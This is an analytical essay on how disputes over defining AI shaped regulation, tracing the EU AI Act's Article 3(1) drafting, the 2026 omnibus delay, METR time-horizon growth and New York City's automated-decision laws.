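# How disputes over the definition of AI have affected its regulation

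## What a legal definition of AI decides, and how a dispute over it can cost time

Legislators who write a law on artificial intelligence (AI) have to include a scope definition, the clause that sets which systems, models or companies the law's duties apply to. Since 2018 lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have argued at length over the terms in these clauses, chiefly "AI system", "general-purpose AI model" and "frontier model". In *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2022) blames much of policymakers' trouble on the difficulty of agreeing on a definition. Whether that is fair in a given case depends on what else was delaying the law at the time.

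*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides a regulation's scope into four parts: what it regulates, whom, where, and from when. Most disputes over the scope of AI regulation concern the first part. A statute typically applies to "AI systems" and defines that term in a separate sentence. Changing a few words of the definition can exempt a whole industry from the statute's duties without changing the duties themselves.

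Suppose a country passes a law requiring any lender that uses an AI system in deciding on a loan to tell the applicant and keep records for an inspector. A bank has three tools. The first is a spreadsheet formula, written by an employee, that caps each loan at four times the applicant's income. The second is a credit-scoring model, fitted to thousands of past loans, that estimates who will repay. The third is a chatbot that reads each application and summarizes it for the loan officer.

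| Wording of the definition | Spreadsheet formula | Credit-scoring model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any computation that assists a human decision" | In | In | In |
| "Software that learns from data to produce scores, recommendations or decisions" | Out | In | Arguable, since a summary is none of these |
| The same, with "or content" added | Out | In | In |
| "A model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations" | Out | Out | In, if the model behind it is large enough |

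The bank does the same business under all four wordings. If the legislators are worried about unfair lending, the wording about arithmetic operations fails to cover the scoring model, which has the most influence on who gets credit. A law is under-inclusive when it leaves out systems that pose the risk it targets, and over-inclusive when it covers systems that don't. The wording about "any computation" may be over-inclusive, because it requires the bank to send out notices about a multiplication.

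### Models, systems and thresholds

The chatbot in the example is a system built on a model, and many laws treat the two separately. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface through which inputs and outputs pass. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT model underneath it is a model. The distinction matters because different companies often make the model and the system. In a Chinese case over an app called AlienChat, a court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material but held the maker of the underlying model blameless, reasoning that components added at the system level had drawn the material out. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and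 reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but 43 of "AI model", although the newest legal duties apply to models.

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task and can be built into many products. The term comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024, which describes such a model as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable in existence, and each law sets its own cutoff. California sets it at 10^26 training operations.

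That number is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or presumption applies. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to perform 10^26 of them, a one followed by 26 zeros.

Legislators use training compute as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for danger. Compute can become a poor measure of danger, so some lawmakers prefer a capability trigger, which applies when tests show that a model can do specified things, however its developer trained it. Others prefer a company-based trigger, which is based on the developer's revenue or research spending. A legislature can also let an agency change a definition or threshold without a new act, which is called a delegated update.

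### Why AI is hard to define

The computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal, written with three colleagues, for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that it was a marketing term even then and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Bender's examples of what is now called AI include programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. A regulator worried about face matching has little reason to regulate chess programs.

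The label also moves. McCarthy is supposed to have complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more".

Schuett derived six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US legal principles and good drafting practice. The definition should avoid over-inclusion and under-inclusion, be precise, be understandable to people without expert knowledge, be easy to apply with the information usually available, and be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. Schuett found that existing definitions of AI clearly met only the flexibility requirement. Whether they were understandable and easy to apply was debatable, and they failed the other three. Several define AI by comparison with human intelligence, which is itself in dispute, and others replace "intelligence" with "goal", which is no easier to define. Schuett concedes that the grading is subjective. Still, one would expect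 old definitions to be flexible but imprecise, because a definition from the 1960s can survive for decades if it is too loose for anything to contradict it.

O'Shaughnessy describes much the same tension as two trade-offs. The first is between defining AI by analogy with people ("tasks that normally require human intelligence") and defining it by technical traits. A definition based on human analogy can cover new inventions, while a technical one gives courts a more definite test but dates quickly. The second is between a broad scope that includes traditional statistical methods and a narrow one limited to complex modern systems.

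People who build AI and people who write policy about it tend to make the first of these choices differently. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) surveyed AI researchers twice, in May and July 2019, and analysed the answers of 98 in one survey and 86 in the other. They also looked for definitions in 40 English-language policy documents published by governments, companies and non-governmental organisations between 2017 and 2019. They compared the two groups using a scheme from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which sorts definitions by whether they measure a machine against humans or against an ideal of correct reasoning and effective action.

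Eighteen researchers in one survey wrote their own definitions, and 72% of these were of the "ideal" type. The other survey offered four ready-made definitions; 65% of researchers picked an ideal one as the best, and 66% chose the ideal categories as most important to characterising AI. By contrast, 57% of the definitions in the policy documents compared AI to human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. By a cruder measure, 28% of researchers' definitions and 62% of those in the documents contained the word "human".

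Krafft and colleagues also asked researchers whether six devices were AI, this time without giving them a definition. The researchers agreed much more on this question. Of those asked, 93% said yes to the voice assistant Siri, 80% to automated licence plate readers and 74% to software that compares police booking photographs. Only 11% said yes to infrared cameras, and none did to binoculars. They were most divided over the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% considered AI. City employees in earlier research had not regarded the plate readers or the photograph software as AI, so a law that let them decide what counted as AI could have missed both.

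The study is limited as evidence about legislation because it had only eighteen written definitions, its respondents were volunteers, largely from mailing lists, and its policy documents were mostly guidance rather than law. One of its conclusions is also partly out of date. Krafft and colleagues feared that human-based definitions would suit only hypothetical future machines and miss the systems already in use. A chatbot of 2026 easily meets most such definitions, though a plate reader still may not.

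### Postponement, misdirection and obsolescence

A dispute over a definition can do three different kinds of damage, each needing its own evidence.

Disputes over a definition can delay regulation. O'Shaughnessy gives the example of a New York City task force on automated decision systems. A city agency warned the task force that its definition might cover spreadsheet formulas, and by the end of its eighteen months the task force had narrowed its ambitions to settling what the term covered. Krafft and colleagues cite the international talks on autonomous weapons, where disagreement about what counts as one was a major barrier to consensus. But a dispute over the definition delays a law only if the law would otherwise have been ready sooner, so it adds no delay when a longer dispute over money or jurisdiction is going on at the same time.

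A poor definition can misdirect regulation, so that the rules cover the wrong things. *You Might Be a Robot* (Casey and Lemley, 2020) warns of "disastrous" legal definitions that legislators wrote with one target in mind but that hit others, and suggests that some laws may already treat human beings as robots. Drafters who think only of impressive machines can easily make the opposite error and leave out simpler systems that cause harm. In 2020, after the coronavirus pandemic forced the cancellation of British school examinations, regulators used an algorithm to produce grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. Its statistical methods were decades old, but it had the bias problems people associate with complex AI, and several senior civil servants resigned after students and parents protested. A definition limited to modern machine learning would not have covered it. For this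 reason, O'Shaughnessy advises regulators to start with a broad definition and narrow it only where enforcement requires it or the harm is peculiar to complex systems.

A definition can become obsolete as technology changes, possibly before the duties that depend on it take effect. An influential definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, listed "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" as the outputs of an AI system. Programs that generate pictures and text arguably fell outside it, and EU drafters added the word "content". A numerical threshold for computation is harder to fix if developers find ways to build more capable systems with the same amount of computation, because somebody must have the authority to change the number.

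The remedies get in each other's way. More time spent on the wording may prevent misdirection, and it gives the technology longer to change.

### The case for taking the time

There is a reasonable argument for waiting for a good definition. In the United States, a court can strike down a law so vague that people "must necessarily guess at its meaning", as the Supreme Court put it in 1926. The EU's similar principle of legal certainty requires that people be able to find out precisely what their obligations are. Schuett cites both doctrines as reasons for precision. But they apply to laws in general, and Schuett gives no example of a court using either to invalidate an AI law, so the risk exists in principle but is hard to estimate.

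Loose wording also gives companies room to evade regulation. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images, told privacy regulators that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database. Clearview went on operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute that split mainly to differences in privacy law, so the example shows how a company can use an unclear boundary but is weak evidence that the tactic works. A definition that is too wide, meanwhile, burdens people who pose no danger. The Law Society of Ireland's *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task* observes that a simple autofill tool and GPT-4 are both technically AI systems, though they are hardly comparable.

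Courts, however, deal with imprecise words every day. Schuett replies that vagueness comes in degrees, that "AI" is very vague, and that leaving the matter to judges passes the problem to them without solving it. This is a good answer if the only choice is between defining AI well and defining it badly, but there are other options. Schuett proposes leaving "AI" out of the scope clause and naming the risky technique, use or capability instead, such as facial recognition in law enforcement. O'Shaughnessy suggests that a legislature pass a broad definition and let an agency write the precise ones, or in some settings do without a definition and make those who cause the harm liable for it.

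Governments often make binding rules that affect general-purpose AI without waiting to define it. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of frontier models, and found that three-quarters of the binding instruments bearing on general-purpose AI do not define it. Outside the EU, however, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Duties fell mostly on the businesses that deploy or buy AI, which existing regulators already supervised. A missing definition may therefore narrow what the rules cover even where it does not delay them.

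### What nine months can cost

How much a postponement matters depends on how fast AI changes while the drafters argue. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals carry out a set of tasks while METR records how long they take, and AI agents then attempt each task several times. METR fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for humans. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the agent may finish much sooner.

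Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude for METR that the abilities useful in AI research and development are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Suppose, for the sake of a calculation, that time horizons double every 3.6 months. If a dispute then holds up a law for nine months, the horizon doubles 9 ÷ 3.6 = 2.5 times, and

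growth during the delay = 2^(9/3.6) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7.

If the best model could manage a four-hour task on the day the law should have taken effect, the best model on the day it does take effect can manage a task of nearly 23 hours. A year's delay multiplies the task length by about ten, and a six-week delay multiplies it by about 1.3.

The figure of 5.7 depends on the assumed doubling time of 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves were much less certain. A 10% change in either direction would put the factor between 4.8 and 6.9.

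Even with the right doubling time, the factor would describe METR's tasks, not AI in general. Those tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different absolute levels, and expects horizons to vary enormously across all economically valuable work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and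 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR-based extrapolations implied. A doubling time taken from benchmarks therefore probably overstates the growth for messy work.

A horizon 5.7 times as long does not make a model 5.7 times as dangerous. The harm from a nine-month delay depends on the law. Applicants whom an old credit-scoring model has been turning down lose nine months of protection, however fast software agents improve. But if a law is meant to make developers test models for hacking ability before release, several generations of model may have gone out untested during the delay. The doubling time of 3.6 months is also an assumption, and the calculation for a delay in 2019 would need a figure from those years.

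Seven legislative episodes in the European Union and the United States between 2018 and 2026 offer evidence on how often a definition was really to blame. Four questions apply to each:

1. What was in dispute? Two sides may fight over the word "AI" when their real difference is about which companies should pay.
2. How long did it take to get from the proposal to duties in force? The date of signature can mislead, since many laws take effect years later.
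3. Does the record tie lost time or lost coverage to the definition, or to something else, such as an election, lobbying over the duties themselves, or a shortage of technical standards?
4. What did AI become able to do in the meantime, and did it matter for the harm the law was meant to prevent?

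## The definition of an "AI system" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. It bans a few uses, including social scoring by governments. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, education, essential services and policing, and it requires chatbot makers to disclose that users are talking to a machine. Most other uses carry few duties or none. The rules therefore cover a program only if it counts as an AI system and has a regulated use. The EU institutions argued about both conditions and took from April 2021 to the end of 2023 to agree on the definition of an AI system.

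### The Commission's list of techniques

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal on 21 April 2021. It defined an AI system as software that could generate "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by humans, provided that the developers had used at least one technique listed in Annex I. The annex had three entries:

- machine learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which reason from rules and facts that specialists have written down;
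- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, traces the definition's wording through every draft and identifies the entry on statistics and search as the main problem. Almost all software uses methods of this kind, so critics warned that the Act could apply to virtually any computer program.

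In the public consultation, businesses and campaigners objected to the list for opposite reasons. Intel, IBM and the trade association DigitalEurope called the definition too broad. AlgorithmWatch, a German group that campaigns on automated decision-making, thought it too narrow and wanted the law to cover algorithmic and automated decisions whatever the technique behind them. AlgorithmWatch and several academic groups also feared that developers could evade a closed list by choosing a method that wasn't on it.

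Supporters of a narrow definition argued that machine learning creates problems that ordinary software does not. Its outputs can be hard to predict and its reasoning hard to inspect. They saw no reason for small software firms to pay to solve problems their products didn't have. Published estimates of compliance costs ranged from about €5,000 to €400,000, though critics disputed their precision.

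Renda and Engler (2023) answered in *What's in a Name?*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, that simple programs do comparable damage. Someone refused a benefit can't tell how a linear regression works any better than a neural network unless the agency explains it, and examples of racial and gender bias in computer programs go back to the 1970s. They added that a broad definition is less burdensome than it seems, because the Commission expected fewer than 10% of AI systems to be high-risk. This considerably weakens the industry argument, since a spreadsheet that counted as AI but had no high-risk use would have carried almost no duties. Their description of Annex I as another filter is less convincing, because a list that includes "statistical approaches" excludes very little.

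They proposed combining a broad definition with regulatory discretion. A new AI Office would work with each sector's regulators to specify which techniques and applications count as high-risk in, say, health care or border control. They also pointed out that the Commission could add new techniques to Annex I through a delegated update, whereas amending a narrow definition in the body of the Act could take years.

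### The Council's and Parliament's versions

Many national governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, worried that the Act would cover traditional software. They rewrote the definition in 2022, while France and then the Czech Republic chaired the talks. The Council's text of 25 November dropped Annex I. It required a system to have "elements of autonomy" and to use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches to infer how to achieve its objectives. A recital, an explanatory paragraph that guides how an EU law is read but imposes no duties, added that a system running only on rules written by people should not count as AI.

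The Council's change narrowed the scope less than it appeared to. As Trincado Castán notes, other recitals brought back logistic regression, Bayesian estimation and search methods as ways of building the two remaining kinds of AI. The change mainly excluded software that used those methods for other purposes, along with programs whose rules were written entirely by people.

In the European Parliament, the Legal Affairs Committee's draft opinion of March 2022 went further than the Council and proposed leaving out logic-based systems. Parliament as a whole instead adopted a broader definition in its position of 14 June 2023, which listed no techniques and covered any "machine-based system" that operated with some autonomy and could generate "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" affecting its surroundings. Parliament took most of this from the OECD's 2019 definition to match international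 usage. As a result, it also left out "content", about six months after the release of ChatGPT, and had to add a recital treating content as a kind of prediction. The recitals also described learning, reasoning and modelling as the key characteristics of AI, but the definition itself required none of them and, read literally, covered a great deal of old software.

The OECD revised its definition on 8 November 2023, partly to inform the AI Act, according to a Euractiv report that Trincado Castán cites. The revision combined wording from all three EU drafts: the Commission's "content", the Council's idea that a system "infers", and Parliament's "explicit or implicit objectives". This mix probably made the definition easier for each institution to accept. The negotiators reached a political agreement on the whole Act on 8 December 2023, and its Article 3(1) follows the OECD text almost word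 for word. The main difference is that the OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, while the EU drafters put both inside the definition.

### What Article 3(1) requires

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition into seven elements:

1. The thing must be a "machine-based system". This covers any combination of hardware and software, including quantum computers and even biological systems that compute.
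2. Its makers must have "designed [it] to operate with varying levels of autonomy".
3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may go on learning while in use. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes can still qualify.
4. It has "explicit or implicit objectives". A developer can write a goal into the code, or an observer can deduce one from the system's behaviour.
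5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
6. The outputs are things "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions".
7. They "can influence physical or virtual environments", which includes moving a robot arm and altering a flow of data.

The autonomy requirement excludes very little software, so only the inference requirement could exclude much. Autonomy rules out systems designed to run solely under full manual control. A program is autonomous enough if it takes data that a person typed in and produces an output that nobody specified exactly, as a pocket calculator arguably does.

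The Act's scope therefore depends almost entirely on the word "infers". A machine-learning system qualifies because it has learned from data how to produce its outputs, and an expert system qualifies if it reasons from the knowledge encoded in it. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The word "infers" first entered the drafting of the Act in the Council's documents, but Trincado Castán found no explanation of it there, and the OECD did not define it either. The negotiators later had to write a long recital to give it a meaning.

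According to the European Commission, "infers how to" refers to the phase in which developers build the system. A model that stops learning at release still counts as an AI system, because it learned beforehand. This reading also helps prevent an evasion Renda and Engler had described, in which a developer translates a trained model into step-by-step code and presents it as an ordinary rule-based program. The translated code should still count as an AI system, because people did not devise all of its rules.

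### The guidelines of February 2025

The definition and the Act's bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on 6 February and formally adopted them on 29 July. The guidelines came too late to help anyone prepare for the bans, though the delay itself did little harm because the Act's penalties did not apply until August. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission has promised to update the guidelines as practical questions arise.

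The guidelines exclude several kinds of program:

- systems that speed up or improve mathematical optimisation, such as a machine-learning component that approximates cloud physics inside a weather model;
- basic data processing, such as database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and dashboards of past sales;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions without having learned from data;
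- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

Some of these exclusions depend on a program's age or performance, although Article 3(1) mentions neither. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. It also excludes systems that use machine learning if a basic statistical rule could match their performance. Adaptiveness is optional under the Act, but the Commission justifies some exclusions partly by the systems' limited capacity to adjust their outputs autonomously.

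The guidelines leave it unclear whether logistic regression counts as an AI system. Logistic regression is a statistical formula that weights the facts of a case and turns the total into a probability, so it is well suited to risk scores. The guidelines mention "linear or logistic regression" in the exclusion for optimisation, which could mean that regression models are outside the Act, or only that tools for speeding up regression are. Elsewhere they list fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of an AI system, so a fraud detector built with logistic regression fits both the exclusion and the example.

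The Irish Council for Civil Liberties responded to the Commission's guidelines within a day, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The Commission itself accepts that no exhaustive list is possible and that each system needs its own assessment. That is reasonable for a word as general as "infers", but it leaves a provider with a borderline product about as unsure as before whether the product counts as an AI system.

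### Three systems under each version

Suppose a welfare agency uses three programs. The first is a risk score, built by logistic regression on past cases, that estimates how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. The second flags claims using rules that officials wrote themselves, such as one requiring an inspector to visit anyone who has changed address twice in a year. The third is a chatbot, built on a large language model, that answers claimants' questions.

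| Version | Risk score | Hand-written rules | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | In | Probably in, as a logic-based approach | In |
| Council, November 2022 | In | Out | In |
| Parliament, June 2023 | In | In on the wording of the article, doubtful on the recital | In, with content treated as prediction |
| OECD, November 2023 | In | Arguable, since "infers" has no definition | In |
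| Article 3(1) with its recital | In | Out | In |
| Article 3(1) as the guidelines read it | Doubtful | Out | In |

The chatbot is an AI system under every version of the definition. ChatGPT was released days after the date of the Council's text. It created serious problems for the Act's risk categories, because a model with many uses has no single intended purpose, but almost none for the definition, which had listed "content" as an output since 2021.

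The drafting of the definition mattered most for hand-written rules. Whether the Act covers the risk score came into doubt only in February 2025, fourteen months after the deal, through a document that does not bind courts. If the Court of Justice reads the exclusion for regression broadly, the Act will not cover some scores that would otherwise fall under its high-risk rules. The British exam algorithm of 2020, which used decades-old statistical methods, might fall outside the Act for the same reason.

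A claimant who loses money because of a bad rule is harmed equally whether a person wrote the rule or a model learned it. Data-protection law applies to all three programs, so the claimant still has some rights when the AI Act doesn't apply. But the agency avoids the Act's duties on high-risk systems, which gives it a reason to prefer written rules even where a learned model would be more accurate. Renda and Engler warned about this incentive. The boundary is also unclear. If officials expanded their list into a program that chained hundreds of rules together to reach a recommendation, it would start to resemble the early medical expert systems that the guidelines count as AI, but neither the Act nor the guidelines give a test for when such a program becomes AI.

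Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, think that Article 3(1) is the wrong kind of definition for practical regulation. They call it conceptual because it separates AI from other things, and so establishes who has jurisdiction, but does not specify what a regulator should examine. They compare AI to an octopus, which should be defined by its three hearts and eight limbs because its colour changes. For AI, they propose three permanent components (the decision model, the data and the interface) and identify nine issues within them, such as biased training data and the protection of vulnerable users. They based the scheme on their own experience, a review of more than twenty policy papers and reports, and five interviews. Their decision model explicitly includes logistic regression together with the rule that turns its result into action, so it would clearly cover the welfare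 agency's score.

Tomić and Štimac were writing about the Act itself, before operational guidelines existed, so their criticism does not concern the exclusions in the February 2025 guidelines. They also expect the definition of the Act's scope to address problems that the Act handles through its duties. Once a system is high-risk, separate articles cover its data, documentation and human oversight. Their criticism is stronger for products below that level, where biased data in a consumer application may go unregulated. However, that gap comes from the risk categories, and rewriting Article 3(1) would not close it.

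### Whether the definition held up the deal

The definition was unsettled for almost all of the nearly 32 months between the proposal and the political agreement. On 26 September 2023, Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act* (2023), a law firm's briefing, reported that the institutions had still not agreed on it and that industry feared the law would cover simple spreadsheet calculations. The negotiators must have settled the wording in the remaining ten weeks or so, most likely after the OECD published its revised definition on 8 November.

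However, other disputes were open at the same time, so the institutions would still have had no deal on the rest of the Act if they had agreed on Article 3(1) in the summer. In September, Parliament still wanted to ban more systems than the Council did, including software that processes facial images from the internet. In mid-November, after the OECD had published its text, France, Germany and Italy were still resisting binding rules for foundation models, roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Tomić and Štimac also mention divergent national interests and disagreement about risk levels and data privacy.

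Negotiating the definition took time, some of which might have gone to the other disputes, and this could have delayed the Act by a few weeks. But there is no recorded stage at which the definition alone was delaying an otherwise finished Act.

### The digital omnibus and the high-risk duties

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but gave companies time to prepare. Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and access to essential services, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" on AI, postponed both. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

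| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The legislators' reasons, given in the recitals, were that technical standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. The Act presumes that a system built to a harmonised standard complies with the corresponding duties. Without such standards, each company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" risk management or data quality means. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, an implementation timeline by its research service, records that the Commission requested the standards from two European standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then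 an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

The definition of an AI system was not among the stated reasons for the delay, and the omnibus left Article 3(1) unchanged. The standards bodies could start work without an agreed definition, because the Commission requested the standards about seven months before the institutions settled the wording. The standards also deal mainly with how a provider should manage a high-risk system, and most of that would be the same under a broader or narrower definition of AI. Settling Article 3(1) a year earlier would probably not have brought the high-risk duties into force any sooner.

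An AI system in a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". The legislators found the Act's definition of that term too unclear for providers to apply and feared that it made too many systems high-risk. Under the omnibus's new wording, a component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component meant only for convenience or better performance does not, although one whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component. The omnibus also changed how the Act applies to the machinery industry, without amending the definition of an "AI system". It moved machinery into a part of the Act's annexes to which most of the Act does not directly apply, and equivalent requirements are due under machinery law by August 2028.

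Late standards may not fully explain the postponement. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the EU presented the omnibus as a way to simplify rules and improve competitiveness, but argues that it mostly gained time. Raposo sees the underlying faults as overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. If that is right, political pressure to lighten the duties contributed to the postponement alongside the missing standards, neither of which has much to do with what counts as AI.

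For some systems, the effect will last longer than the sixteen months. The Act has a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, and the omnibus confirms that it also covers further units of the same type and model, as long as the design does not change significantly. A lender that introduces a new credit-scoring system in November 2027 can therefore keep using it after December without meeting the new requirements.

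## Laws on automated decisions in New York City and Colorado

Under the EU's AI Act, a program's use matters only if the program counts as an AI system. Lawmakers in New York City and Colorado focused more on how a program is used. They wanted to regulate software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a public service, and they argued mainly about how much a program must contribute to a decision before the law should cover it.

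### The New York City task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city. Vacca had been unable to explain to constituents why these systems treated them as they did. City officials objected that the bill would be hard to carry out, would create security risks and might let people game the systems. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019) traces the bill's amendments. One draft would have required a public list of systems with a description of each. By December negotiators had dropped both requirements, and the bill only created a task force to make recommendations. The council passed it 47–0, and it became Local Law 49 of 2018 without the mayor's signature.

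Local Law 49 defined an automated decision system as "computerized implementations of algorithms" used "to make or assist in making decisions". Read literally, this definition included ordinary spreadsheet use. In its final report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) gave the example of a clerk who types figures into a spreadsheet, adds them up and looks at the total.

Some members wanted to keep the definition broad because a narrower one might leave out a tool that deserved scrutiny. Others thought a broad one would divert the city's attention to trivial tools and make any recommendation unworkable. They considered alternatives "over many months" without agreeing on one. According to Richardson, the definition took up most of the meetings in the autumn of 2018 and the following winter. In April 2019, eleven months after the mayor appointed the members, the chairs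 admitted to the council that the task force still had no agreed definition and had not examined a single system the city was using.

The report, published in November 2019, contained neither a new definition nor a list of the city's systems. It proposed a central office to write guidelines for prioritizing systems, based on factors such as their effect on people's liberty or finances and how easily someone could explain them. Members could not agree on whether to give this office enforcement powers. By the end they had reviewed four systems, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. In WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019), Meredith Whittaker, a former task force member who co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the report "could have been written without a task force convened".

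O'Shaughnessy cites this episode as a case where arguing over a definition used up time meant for policy, which is partly right. The argument weakened the report's contents but didn't make it late, because the task force took the eighteen months the law allowed.

The city's reluctance to share information probably did more damage than the definition. Task force members from outside government repeatedly asked to see real examples, but the chairs told the council in April 2019 that the city had no plans to compile a list. Without examples, the members had to argue about the definition in the abstract. A coalition of outside advocates and researchers had agreed on a definition by August 2018, according to a letter on the task force's history by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019). A week after the April hearing, AI Now published its own chart of systems known to be in use in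 the city, which it compiled from press reports and public documents without needing the task force's definition.

These groups were parties to the dispute, and none of them would have had to run an oversight scheme under the definition they preferred. Still, the official report confirms the most important facts, including the many months and the four systems. It also records the other side's reasons. Some members thought it was hard to pick examples under so broad a definition, and worried about privacy, security and trade secrets. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes a non-government member who rejected the first reason and thought that whether a spreadsheet counted should depend on what an agency used it for.

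The city eventually started listing its tools in annual reports under a later law, Local Law 35. In a report of his own, the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, criticized the city's reliance on agencies to report their own systems. A city spokesperson responded by telling City & State New York (2026) that the city's March 2026 report had documented a record number of tools.

### How an employer can fall outside Local Law 144

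New York City's next law on automated decisions, Local Law 144, was enacted in December 2021 and applies to private employers. It bars them from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is about 0.84. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing the figure, although other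 laws against discrimination still apply.

The council evidently wanted to avoid a definition that covered spreadsheets. The one enacted by New York City (2021) excludes tools such as spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters, provided that they neither support a decision nor materially affect people. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then had to write rules explaining the rest of the definition, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed the definition considerably.

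| Part of the definition | Local Law 144 (2021) | City rules (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI | The same, but a computer must at least partly choose the inputs and their weights to improve accuracy |
| Output | A "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation | A prediction or classification, including a ranking; translation and transcription don't count |
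| Part in the decision | Must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | Must be the only factor, outweigh every other single factor, or overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors |

In New York City, whether an employer needs an audit can depend on whether a software score outweighs every other factor in the decision. Suppose an employer gives each applicant a total mark made up of a software score (40%), an interview (40%) and a work sample (20%). The employer needs no audit, because the software score doesn't outweigh the interview. If it changes the weights to 45%, 35% and 20%, it does need one. Yet a ten-point difference in the software score changes the total by 4 points under the first weights and 4.5 under the second. Most people would say the software substantially assists the decision in both cases.

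An employer who uses no formal weights can avoid the audit requirement even more easily, because it can describe the score as one consideration among several. Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm, pointed out in the month the rules appeared that they seemed to let employers use a tool without an audit outside the three listed situations.

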